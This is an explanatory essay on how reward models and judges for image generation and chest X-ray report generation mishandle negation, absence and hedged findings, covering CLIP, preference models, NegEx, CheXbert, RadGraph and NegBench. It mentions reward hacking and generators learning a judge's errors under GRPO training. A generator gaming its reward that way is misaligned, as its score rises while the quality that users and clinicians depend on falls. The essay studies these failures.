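# Negation, absence and hedged findings as blind spots in vision-language reward models

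## Judges, rewards and the statements they must read

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A radiology report generator takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and produces the report a radiologist would otherwise write. Developers of both need to know how good the outputs are, but there are far too many for people to rate each one. So they use a judge, a model that takes a generated image or text and returns a number, higher for better.

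Developers can average that number over a set of test prompts to compare two generators. They can also have a generator produce many candidates for one prompt and keep only the highest-scoring one. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both this practice and training as standard uses of a judge. In training, the number serves as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Unlike picking the best candidate, training changes the generator itself, so the generator may learn the judge's mistakes.

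Some of those mistakes concern very small words. Changing "without" to "with" in the prompt "a desk without a lamp" produces a request for exactly the picture that the user ruled out. A short chest X-ray report might read, "No pleural effusion. Possible left basal opacity; pneumonia cannot be excluded." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A basal opacity is a pale patch at the bottom of a lung, where something denser than air has blocked the X-rays; infection, fluid or a partly collapsed lung can cause one. Deleting "No" turns the absence of an effusion into a finding of one. This reverses the statement's polarity, meaning whether it affirms or denies its content. Deleting "Possible" makes the suspected opacity definite. A judge that gives the edited text the same score as the original has a blind spot, and where to look for it depends on how the judge works.

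### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge to describe is the contrastive model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the best-known one, CLIP, from two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in a common version), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. They trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step raised the cosine between the vectors of true pairs and lowered it for every wrong combination in the batch. The cosine measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

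After training, the cosine can also serve as a quality score. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) multiplies it by 2.5, sets negative values to zero, and uses the result to grade different captions for the same image. Developers of image generators use the cosine to compare different images for the same prompt, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the plain cosine as one of its rewards.

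In this design, the text network processes the whole prompt "a desk without a lamp" but outputs only one vector, with no access to the picture. The image network has no access to the prompt. For "without" to affect the score correctly, it has to shift the text vector away from those of pictures of desks with lamps, because no later step checks the picture for a lamp.

A preference reward model starts from people's choices. Its developers show people several images for the same prompt, record which they like better, and train a model to predict the choice. The usual recipe gives each image a score r and sets

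P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The larger the gap between the scores, the more confident the prediction. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected about 137,000 such comparisons. Their annotators worked through 8,878 prompts from real users, rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the images. The resulting model combines image and text features through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates the parts of one input to the parts of the other, before it produces a score.

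For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. They used more than half a million of these choices to retrain a version of CLIP, which they named PickScore. PickScore is a contrastive model trained as a preference reward model, and it still turns the prompt and the image into one vector each. A weakness that comes from packing a prompt into a single vector could therefore well survive the retraining. HPSv2, another common judge of this kind, also learns from large numbers of human choices.

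Preference data record which image a user chose, but not why. As Su and colleagues point out, the two images in a pair often differ in style, visual defects and correctness at once, so a model can predict many choices from looks alone. Suppose a user asks for a desk without a lamp and gets one picture of a handsome desk with a small lamp at the edge and another of a smeared, crooked desk with no lamp. The user may well pick the handsome one, and the training data will then contain another example in which the preferred image includes an object the prompt excluded.

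A question-answering judge is a vision-language model that answers a question about an image. Su and colleagues describe a simple version that asks whether this is a good image of the prompt and uses the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. In *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark of negated prompts, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) compare this with asking a separate question for each object and each statement. For the desk, the questions would be "Is there a desk?", where the right answer is "yes", and "Is there a lamp?", where it is "no".

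When the question contains the whole prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", the judge has to interpret "without". When the prompt has been split into separate questions, the judge only has to recognize whether there is a lamp, because the negation is stored in the expected answer, "no". An intermediate version asks separate questions but keeps the negative wording ("Is the desk without a lamp?"). A result for one of these procedures may not hold for the others, even when the underlying model is the same.

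The question about the desk also matters. Elfatairy and colleagues note that a generator can satisfy a negated requirement by leaving out the object it applies to. A picture of an empty room, for example, contains no lamp. A generator can also succeed by luck when the forbidden thing was unlikely to appear anyway, as in their example of a cup that is not flying. Lamps often stand on desks, so the lamp prompt is a fairer test than the cup prompt.

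Training runs often add together scores from several judges. The reward in *AR-GRPO* (2025) combines CLIP, HPSv2, an image-quality score and ratings from a vision-language model. *STAGE* (2025) tests a mixture of a preference score, an object detector and a question-answering model. Such a detector looks for named objects without interpreting the sentence. Depending on the weights, one judge's error may outweigh another's correct score.

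Report-comparing metrics score how well a generated report agrees with a reference report, usually the one a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) trains a chest X-ray report generator with one such metric, RadCliQ, which combines four comparisons. BLEU counts shared runs of words. BERTScore compares words through vectors from a language model, so near-synonyms also earn credit. The third comparison uses CheXbert, a report labeler, which is software that reads report text and assigns a status to each finding on a fixed list. The fourth, RadGraph, extracts clinical terms and the relations between them and measures the overlap. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) also builds rewards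 from CheXbert and RadGraph. A newer metric, GREEN, uses a large language model to look for clinically significant errors in the generated report. *EditGRPO* (2025) lists GREEN's running time and cost as drawbacks.

None of these calculations use the X-ray. The generator receives the image, but the metric receives only two texts, so if the generator reports an effusion that the radiologist overlooked, it loses reward for a correct finding. Evidence about these metrics is therefore evidence about how software compares texts. An experiment in which CLIP ignores "without" is not evidence about RadCliQ, because RadCliQ never matches a text against an image. RadCliQ may also have trouble with "no", but that trouble would have a different cause and would need a separate test.

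The text also comes from a different source in each setting. In image generation, a person writes the request, such as "a desk without a lamp", and the generator cannot change it. A report generator writes "No pleural effusion" itself, so training can change how often it denies findings, hedges them or leaves them out if the metric rewards one of these more than another.

### From a score to a change in the generator

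Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. For each input, the generator produces a group of outputs and the judge scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread, which gives each output a score relative to the others. It then adjusts the generator to make above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a widely used class of image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Because those steps are deterministic, randomness had to be added first. Gundersen and colleagues apply GRPO to X-ray reports, with eight candidate reports for each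 image.

Each picture is scored relative to the others in its group, so the generator can learn only from differences within the group, as Zhang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* Suppose the generator draws 24 pictures for the desk prompt and all of them contain a lamp. Even a perfect judge cannot reward leaving the lamp out, because no picture did so. If some of the pictures lack a lamp, what the generator learns depends on whether the judge ranks them above the rest.

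*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) argues that CLIP may be a poor absolute measure of whether a picture contains the right number of objects, but can still drive improvement if it captures the relative trend within a group. This is sound, but a judge with the wrong trend can drive training in the wrong direction in the same way. If a judge wrongly scores pictures with a lamp slightly above those without one, and the pictures are otherwise much alike, dividing by the small spread in scores turns that slight difference into a full-sized training signal in favor of lamps.

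Developers can also train a generator on a reward score without GRPO. Xu and colleagues, for instance, directly compute how a change in the image would raise the ImageReward score and pass that information back into the generator. Whatever the method, developers worry about reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality or variety of the outputs declines.

### What a chest X-ray report contains

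A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray usually begins with the reason for the examination and any earlier images available for comparison. A findings section then describes the lungs, heart, space around the lungs, bones and any tubes or devices. A short impression at the end states the conclusions. Research on report generators often covers only part of this. Gundersen and colleagues train their generator to write the findings section from one frontal image, and their test reports omit references to earlier studies.

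These reports mix description with inference. *EditGRPO* describes a report as translating image features into clinical language, while also setting out how the findings relate to one another and which diagnoses might explain them. In the example report, pneumonia is an inference, one explanation for an opacity that the radiologist may have seen.

A finding is a single observation that a radiologist may report. In a given text, each finding is affirmed, denied, hedged or unmentioned. The findings for the example report are sorted into these four states below.

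| Finding | Wording in the report | State |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | "No pleural effusion" | Denied |
| Left basal opacity | "Possible left basal opacity" | Hedged |
| Pneumonia | "pneumonia cannot be excluded" | Hedged |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | none | Unmentioned |
| Enlarged heart | none | Unmentioned |

No finding in this radiology report is affirmed. If the radiologist had written only "Left basal opacity", the opacity would be affirmed, and the treating doctor would start looking for its cause. The same states apply to the objects in a prompt: "a desk without a lamp" affirms the desk, denies the lamp and leaves a chair unmentioned. The affirmed part is the main thing the user wants.

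A denial can carry as much information as an affirmation. Zewe's MIT News article, *Study shows vision-language models can't handle queries with negation words*, describes a patient with swelling in the tissue. If the heart is also enlarged, the cause is very likely cardiac. If it is not, there are several other possible causes, so a system that ignores the "not" points the doctor to the wrong one. A system must also identify which finding is negated. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that affirms pneumonia and denies effusion, and another that does the opposite using the same words. The stakes are lower for the person who typed the desk prompt, but a shop that sells the desk without a lamp does not want a lamp in the advertisement.

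Hedges are easier to misread because their wording can resemble another kind of statement. "Cannot be excluded" contains a negation and a verb of exclusion but denies nothing; it means the radiologist still considers pneumonia possible. The doctor should then find out more by examining the patient, ordering a blood test or repeating the X-ray. A reader who mistakes the hedge for an affirmation may prescribe antibiotics for an infection the patient does not have, while one who mistakes it for a denial may send home a patient with untreated pneumonia. The desk prompt has no counterpart to this, since a picture either contains a recognizable lamp or does not, so hedging is mainly a problem for scoring reports.

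The remaining findings are those the text doesn't mention. When a prompt doesn't mention a chair, pictures with and without one both comply. But when a report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, the reader can't tell what the radiologist found. The radiologist may have checked for one, found none and thought it not worth a line, or may not have checked. Often this makes no difference. It does matter if a doctor has just threaded a catheter into a vein near the collarbone, a procedure that sometimes punctures the lung, and ordered the X-ray to make sure that it did not. "No pneumothorax" answers the doctor's question, but if the report never mentions pneumothorax, the doctor has to go back and ask the radiologist.

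## How clinical text states absence, and how software learned to read it

Negation made medical records hard to search long before image generators existed. A researcher could search an archive of dictated reports for "pneumonia", but the results also included patients whose doctors had ruled it out. Search engines of the time ignored most negation words as too common to index, as Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) note in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*.

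Doctors often report that a finding is absent. For a companion study, *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), the same group ran its software over 42,160 reports that doctors at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had dictated in one month. The software marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report, and the share was higher in radiology than elsewhere. It marked 98% of mentions of pneumothorax as absent, 76% of mentions of pleural effusion and 75% of mentions of pneumonia.

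Doctors used just seven phrases for 90% of the negations. In chest X-ray reports, "no" alone accounted for 63% and "no evidence" for another 27%. A fairly simple program could therefore detect most negations.

### A cue, a window and a list of exceptions

The program, called NegEx, relies on a cue, the word or phrase that signals a negation, and on the cue's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", the cue "no" applies to the infiltrates (patches in the lung) but not to the tachycardia (a fast heartbeat).

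NegEx takes one sentence at a time and works as follows:

1. It strips out the punctuation and marks every finding that appears in a standard medical vocabulary.
2. It sets aside pseudo-negations, which contain a negation word but do not deny the finding. "Gram negative" describes a kind of bacterium, and a patient with "no change in" a disease still has the disease.
3. It looks for a cue before each finding, such as "no", "denies" or "without", with at most five words in between. If there is one, it marks the finding absent.
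4. It looks for a cue after the finding, such as "unlikely" in "Aspiration pneumonia is unlikely", with the same limit.
5. It leaves every other finding as "not absent".

Later versions also used terminating words, which Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) describe in *ConText*. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", "but" ends the scope of "denies", so dizziness is still affirmed.

The method works well on one sentence from the 2001 paper: "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema". Cyanosis is a blue tinge of the skin, clubbing is a thickening of the fingertips, and edema is swelling from fluid. NegEx marks cyanosis and edema as findings and detects no pseudo-negation. The cue "no" is right before "cyanosis", and three words separate it from "edema". Both findings fall within the window, so NegEx correctly marks them absent.

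The same paper lists "no cyanosis and positive edema" among the failures. Three words separate "no" from "edema" here too, so NegEx marks the edema absent in a patient who has it, and no window size can get both sentences right. NegEx would have avoided the error if the doctor had written "but", which is a terminating word, instead of "and". Treating "and" as a terminating word would fix this sentence, but NegEx would then miss that "no" also applies to "clubbing" in "no cyanosis and clubbing".

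Three physicians judged 1,235 mentions of findings in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. NegEx caught 78% of the findings that the physicians considered absent (its recall), and 84% of the findings it marked absent really were (its precision). An older program, which applied each negation to the rest of the sentence, had a recall of 88% but a precision of only 68%. A longer window catches more of a long list of absent findings, but it also takes in findings that the doctor affirmed.

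Some of the errors were unrelated to distance. When "not" was the cue, NegEx was right only 58% of the time. "We did not detect an infection" denies the infection, but "We did not treat the infection" presupposes it. The two sentences have the same grammar, so only the meaning of the verb distinguishes them. The developers had also listed "versus" as a negation, which was wrong all 16 times, because "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt between two diagnoses. NegEx had no output for doubt, and Chapman and colleagues concluded that a fuller program would have to model it.

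Researchers who turned to machine learning still found the scope harder to identify than the cue. *ContextD*, which adapts these methods to Dutch, reviews several such systems. One found cues in clinical notes with 99% precision and 96% recall, and scopes with 95% for both. Another correctly identified 88% of negation scopes but only 63% of those of speculative wording.

### Whose finding, and when

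A sentence can mention a condition without negating it even though the patient does not currently have it. In "The patient's father has a history of CHF", the congestive heart failure is the father's, and in "Patient should return if she develops fever", the fever is hypothetical. ConText handles such cases with the same method as NegEx. It labels each condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own by default, and changes one of these labels when the condition falls within the scope of a cue such as "history", "if" or "father". The scope runs to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word ends it sooner.

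Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 1,620 mentions of conditions in 90 emergency department reports. For negation, precision and recall were both 97%. These scores are much higher than NegEx's, but the test was easier. It covered only 55 conditions, and other software had already dealt with words such as "afebrile" (without fever) before ConText ran. For historical conditions, recall was 67% and precision 74%. The cue "history" can refer to years of lung disease or to two days of a blocked nose, and some past events have no cue. Only eight conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText identified four of them.

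X-ray reports raise the same problem in their opening lines, which may give the reason for the examination as "rule out pneumonia". The treating doctor is asking whether the patient has pneumonia, but software that reads this line together with the findings may record pneumonia as present.

### Grammar instead of distance

*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the window with a dependency graph, which links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", both findings depend on "clear" through "of". One NegBio rule marks any finding linked to "clear" in this way as absent, however many words come between them. The early NegEx would miss the effusion in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", because it is more than five words from "clear".

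The gain was large on radiology reports from *The BioScope corpus*, in which annotators had marked negations and their scopes. Precision was 96.1%, up from 70.6% with a later version of NegEx, while recall fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The two programs performed almost equally well on a set of general clinical texts.

Peng and colleagues also measured how ignoring negation affects accuracy. They ran a program that finds medical terms on a public set of radiology reports and counted every mention as a positive finding. Only 13.8% of these positives were correct, largely because of errors on pneumothorax and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). Adding NegEx raised the figure to 77.2%, and adding NegBio raised it to 89.8%. On reports from another hospital, the program scored 72.3% without negation detection and 94.4% with NegBio. The number of errors from ignoring negation therefore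 depends heavily on how often doctors rule out the findings being studied.

Radiologists often write phrases without verbs, such as "No definite pleural effusion seen", and the parser that builds the graph handles these poorly. NegBio also missed the double negative in "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions."

### The labelers inside the report metrics

The CheXpert labeler dealt with that last problem by changing the order of its rules. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues built it for *CheXpert* (2019) to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, using the accompanying reports. It covers 14 categories: 12 abnormalities, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". It works in three stages.

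The software first searches the impression section of the report for mentions of each category, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled for each one.

Next, it classifies each mention using rules on the dependency graph. It checks for certain expressions of uncertainty, then for negation, then for the remaining expressions of uncertainty, and stops at the first match. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a negation rule for "exclude" would mark the pneumothorax absent, but the rule for "cannot exclude" comes first and marks it uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

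Finally, it combines the mentions in each category into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A category with no mentions stays blank. If a report denies an effusion on the left and affirms one on the right, the label is "positive" and doesn't record the side.

Two radiologists labeled 1,000 reports to test the new labeler. Pooled over all categories, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.969 for detecting mentions, 0.952 for negation and 0.848 for uncertainty. On uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, it scored 0.762, compared with 0.167 for NegBio's rules.

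CheXbert, the labeler that RadCliQ uses, replaces the rules with a neural network. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) started from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on Stanford reports, then trained it further on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, along with reworded copies made by translating the reports into German and back.

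On 687 reports from a Boston hospital, CheXbert had an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeler and 0.805 for a radiologist. CheXbert correctly labeled a heart "slightly larger but still within normal range" as not enlarged, whereas the CheXpert labeler's rules had matched the word "larger". CheXbert also correctly treated the lines as absent after "interval removal of PICC lines" (long catheters).

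A version of the network trained only on the rules' output avoided some of the rules' errors but copied others. It detected the uncertainty in "cannot be entirely excluded", which matched none of the rules. Like the rules, however, it treated "mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" as a denial that the middle of the chest is enlarged, although an abnormal contour can also stay unchanged. CheXbert, which was also trained on the radiologists' labels, marked the enlargement as uncertain.

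CheXbert's design is also relevant to contrastive models. It condenses the whole report into one vector and predicts all 14 labels from it, so one vector can carry the difference between "effusion" and "no effusion". Its training directly penalized confusing the two.

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) keeps more detail by using radiologists' labels for individual words or short phrases. Each is marked as anatomy or as an observation, and each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the marked phrases: an observation can be located at a body part, modify another observation or suggest one. In "No pleural effusion", "effusion" would be an absent observation located at "pleural". Because each observation has its own status, software that compares two reports can tell an absent effusion from a present one if it compares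 the status as well as the word.

A network trained on these annotations had an F1 of 0.94 for the marked terms on Boston reports and 0.91 on Stanford reports. For relations, the scores were 0.82 and 0.73.

### What gets lost in a move

Figures like these come from reports that resemble the ones the developers worked with. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested what happens elsewhere. They ran an unmodified NegEx on four collections of clinical text:

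| Collection | F1 for negation, unmodified NegEx | F1 for a model trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| NegEx's own test set | 95.3 | no separate training set |
| Hospital notes, mostly discharge summaries (i2b2) | 82.1 | 93.6 |
| Clinical notes, encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions (MiPACQ) | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Radiology and breast cancer notes (SHARP) | 62.3 | 93.5 |

The SHARP test set contained only 48 negated terms, so its scores are rough, but a gap of 31 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Machine learning did not solve the problem either. Models trained on a single other collection scored between 58.6 and 74.7 on SHARP. Adding training data could even lower a model's score. A model trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4 on NegEx's test set, and adding the other two collections lowered this to 69.9.

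Part of the loss comes from disagreement about what counts as a negation. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" as an absent fever, but those of the other collections did not, because the word contains no separate negation. Wu and colleagues also compared term lengths and types of condition, but none of these differences fully explained the results. They advised annotating some local text before relying on any such tool.

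CheXbert and RadGraph show a similar drop, but experts disagree so much about these reports that a low score does not show that the software misread them. CheXbert scored 0.912 on Stanford reports that its developers had set aside to choose the best version, and 0.798 on Boston reports. The radiologist scored only 0.805 on the Boston reports, so many of CheXbert's remaining errors may be cases on which experts differ. For RadGraph's relations, agreement between radiologists fell from 0.947 on Boston reports to 0.745 on Stanford reports, nearly as low as the network's score.

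Large language models now do part of this work. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used one to label reports for 76 kinds of abnormality instead of 13, then trained a smaller BERT model on the cleaned-up output. CheXbert was trained in a similar way, but with a different teacher model. The smaller model may still learn its teacher's mistakes.

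Software still misses some expressions of doubt. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) applied a language model to reports on X-rays of the arm and shoulder, and the model found only some of the uncertain cases that human readers had identified. There were few such cases, and the reports were in German, so the result may not apply to English reports on chest X-rays.

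Even a perfect reading of the report would not settle what the X-ray shows, because radiologists can disagree about the same image. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of the Stanford and Boston collections. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels that software had derived from the reports. Some of this disagreement comes from the software's errors and some from differences between radiologists. In about a fifth of the cases, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it.

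### Absence without a negation word

Radiologists can report that several findings are absent without writing "no" or naming any of them. For example, "Lungs are clear" means that the lungs contain no consolidation, mass or other opacity. It does not rule out a pleural effusion, which lies outside the lung. To interpret this sentence, software needs some information about anatomy as well as the meaning of "clear".

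Developers have mostly handled such statements phrase by phrase. NegEx left out "unremarkable" as a cue because its developers considered the word too ambiguous, so it missed the denial in "unremarkable for pneumonia". The CheXpert labeler reads "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" as a denial that the middle of the chest is enlarged. *CSI-OMIM*, a search tool for genetic syndromes, treats any phrase with the word "normal" as a negation. It also restricts the cue "no" to phrases that name a disease or abnormality, because a missing body part or function can itself be the abnormality, as in "no left kidney".

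Single terms with a built-in negation, such as "afebrile" or "NAD" (no acute distress), are common enough to affect results. They made up 8.3% of negated terms in the i2b2 training data.

Templates take this further. Radiologists often use a stock sentence for a normal X-ray, and sometimes it is the entire report. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted the most frequent reports in the training data of MIMIC, the Boston collection:

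| Full text of the report | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| No acute cardiopulmonary process | 15,829 |
| No acute intrathoracic process | 4,643 |
| No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality | 4,488 |
| No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process | 1,255 |
| No evidence of pneumonia | 1,014 |

The first four sentences contain a "no", but they apply it to a whole class of conditions. "Acute" limits the denial to new problems and "cardiopulmonary" limits it to the heart and lungs, so an old lung scar or a broken rib is compatible with it. The sentence names none of the CheXpert labeler's 12 abnormalities, so the labeler leaves all 12 blank and marks "No Finding" positive because nothing is positive or uncertain. It would do the same for any other text that mentions no abnormality, whatever the reason.

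Templates also interfere with contrastive training, which treats every other patient's report in the batch as a wrong match for an X-ray. If two patients both have the report "No acute cardiopulmonary process", training pushes the first patient's X-ray away from the second patient's report, although the sentence is true of both. Ko and Park warn that larger batches, which normally help contrastive training, make such mismatches more likely. They add that MIMIC is relatively varied because it includes many intensive care patients, while normal cases can exceed three quarters of the data in general hospitals.

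### Cue, scope, target and status

Newer datasets store the parts of a statement separately. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) records each finding's name, whether it is present or absent, whether the radiologist was definite or tentative, and attributes such as location. The reference labeler in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) distinguishes affirmed, uncertain, negated and unmentioned findings.

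Judge designers can use the same separation to locate an error. The target is the finding or object, and the status is the claim made about it.

| Statement | Cue | Scope | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion" | no | pleural effusion | effusion | absent |
| "No change in pleural effusion" | no | change | effusion | present |
| "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" | cannot exclude | pneumothorax | pneumothorax | uncertain |
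| "Lungs are clear" | clear | lungs | opacities, none of them named | absent |
| "Father has heart failure" | father | heart failure | the father's heart | no information about the patient |

A judge that passes a test of sentences like "No pleural effusion" may have learned only that "no" lowers the score of whatever follows. It would then fail on "No change in pleural effusion". The meaning of a cue word can also depend on its context. The most common hedge Rabaey and colleagues extracted was "or", as in "infection or chronic fibrotic change", but in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" the same word extends a denial to a second finding.

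Image prompts require the same distinctions. The target of "without" is the lamp in "a desk without a lamp", but it is the shade in "a desk with a lamp without a shade", where the user wants the lamp. A judge that has only learned to mark down lamps whenever the prompt contains "without" would score images correctly for the first prompt but penalize correct images for the second.

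## Why a contrastive score can miss the word "no"

CheXbert's single vector preserves the word "no" because its training penalized ignoring it. CLIP's training seldom did.

### What the training objective asks for

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Write s(i, k) for the cosine between image i and caption k. For each image, the objective computes

loss(i) = −log [ exp(κ · s(i, i)) / Σₖ exp(κ · s(i, k)) ],

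where the sum runs over every caption in the batch and κ is a multiplier that training adjusts. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption, so the loss is close to 0 when the true caption wins easily. A matching loss compares each caption with all the images, and training lowers the average of the two.

Suppose one image in the batch shows a desk, and its caption is "a desk without a lamp". The other captions are about weddings, sneakers and mountains. If the true caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the image, the others have 0.10, and κ is 100, then the loss is about 0.00007. The word "desk" is enough to identify the right caption, so encoding "without" as well would barely reduce the loss.

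If one of the other captions is replaced with "a desk with a lamp", a network that ignores "without" gives both desk captions a cosine of 0.30, and the loss rises to about 0.69, roughly ten thousand times higher than before. Training strongly pushes the network to encode the word only when a batch contains a pair of captions like this.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) points out that even a very large batch seldom contains two captions with the same content and opposite polarity. People who caption pictures describe what is in them. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) found negation words in only 2.91 million of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, or 0.70%. Other papers, such as *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026), now cite this figure as a ceiling for CLIP's training data. However, it describes a public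 collection that researchers used to train open versions of CLIP, because OpenAI never released its own data.

The useful share is even smaller. Park and colleagues' examples include a recipe for ribs that promises "You will NOT fail with this technique" and a guide to changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Nothing in either picture corresponds to the negation, so the network can't learn from these examples what an image looks like when an object is absent.

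A caption that does say something is absent can even train the model incorrectly, as Ko and Park found with stock sentences in X-ray reports. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, had the same problem when they prepared their own training data. The caption "An image without a turtle" is true of nearly every other image in the batch, but the objective treats all those images as wrong matches.

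### A dog that still matches "no dog"

CLIP's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but an invented example with three is enough to show the problem. The first coordinate stands for dogs, the second for beaches and the third for negation words. A picture of a dog on a beach has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a picture of an empty beach has (0, 1, 0). Both have a zero in the third place because a photograph contains no negation words. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

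| Text | Vector | Score with dog on beach | Score with empty beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "no dog" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| "a beach" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| "a beach with no dog" | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The vectors for "a dog" and "no dog" differ in the third coordinate, so a program that read that coordinate could always tell them apart. But both image vectors have a zero in that coordinate, so the model scores "no dog" almost as if it were "dog". Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

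The last two rows show a more serious problem for anyone using the score as a judge. For the prompt "a beach", the picture of the empty beach scores higher. Adding "with no dog" makes the picture with the dog score higher, so the user would have done better not to mention dogs.

Real measurements look much like the invented ones. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs labelled with the objects in them. For each kind of object, they ranked the photographs by how well they matched a query such as "a dog", and again by how well they matched "no dog". The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.27 for unrelated queries and 0.95 for trivial rewordings of the same query, so inserting "no" changed the order about as little as rephrasing did.

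They also compared photographs that contained the object with photographs that did not. CLIP scored the photograph with the dog higher 88% of the time when the caption was "a dog", but scored the one without the dog higher only 11.2% of the time when the caption was "no dog". A judge that deleted "no" before scoring would get about 12%. CLIP's ranking comes out backwards because it recognizes the object named in the caption.

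This comparison, with one text and several pictures, is the one that matters when GRPO trains an image generator.

### NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues built the NegBench benchmark to test contrastive models on negation more broadly. Its 79,239 examples, in 18 variants, come from two collections of photographs (COCO and VOC2007), a set of video clips, the CheXpert X-rays, and pairs of synthetic images that differ by one object. For the photographs, the developers chose absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, as a lamp does with a desk.

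One of the two tasks is retrieval. The model receives a caption that affirms some things and denies another, and it succeeds if the right image is among its five best matches. Adding the denial lowered CLIP's success rate on COCO from 54.8% to 48.0%. On the synthetic pairs, the largest drop was 23 points, for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to be more sensitive to sentence structure.

Sammani and colleagues object that this task counts only one image as correct when several may fit. Many photographs match "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", for example. The researchers instead had a vision-language model check CLIP's top result for each caption. The scene matched in 47.2% of cases, and in 40.3% the scene matched and the excluded object was absent. About 85% of the matching scenes therefore lacked the excluded object. But most photographs lack any given object,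 so CLIP could achieve much of this by chance. The retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence for or against CLIP's ability to handle negation.

In the other, more revealing task, the model sees one image and four captions and has to pick the true one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some captions state that an object is present, some state that one is absent, and some do both. CLIP's 39% on COCO was the best result in the main comparison. On VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption stated that an object was present and 3% of the time when it stated that one was absent.

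A model that was merely confused by negation would score about 25%, so a score of 3% needs another explanation. In one VOC2007 question, the picture contains a motorbike, the true caption is "There is no person in this image", and one of the false captions is "This image does not feature a motorbike". A model that ignores "no" and "not" compares only "person" and "motorbike" with the picture, so it picks the motorbike caption. A true denial always names something that isn't in the picture, which makes it the worst match for such a model. CLIP mostly chose captions that deny a clearly visible object, which a model could do by ignoring negation, without any preference for negated captions.

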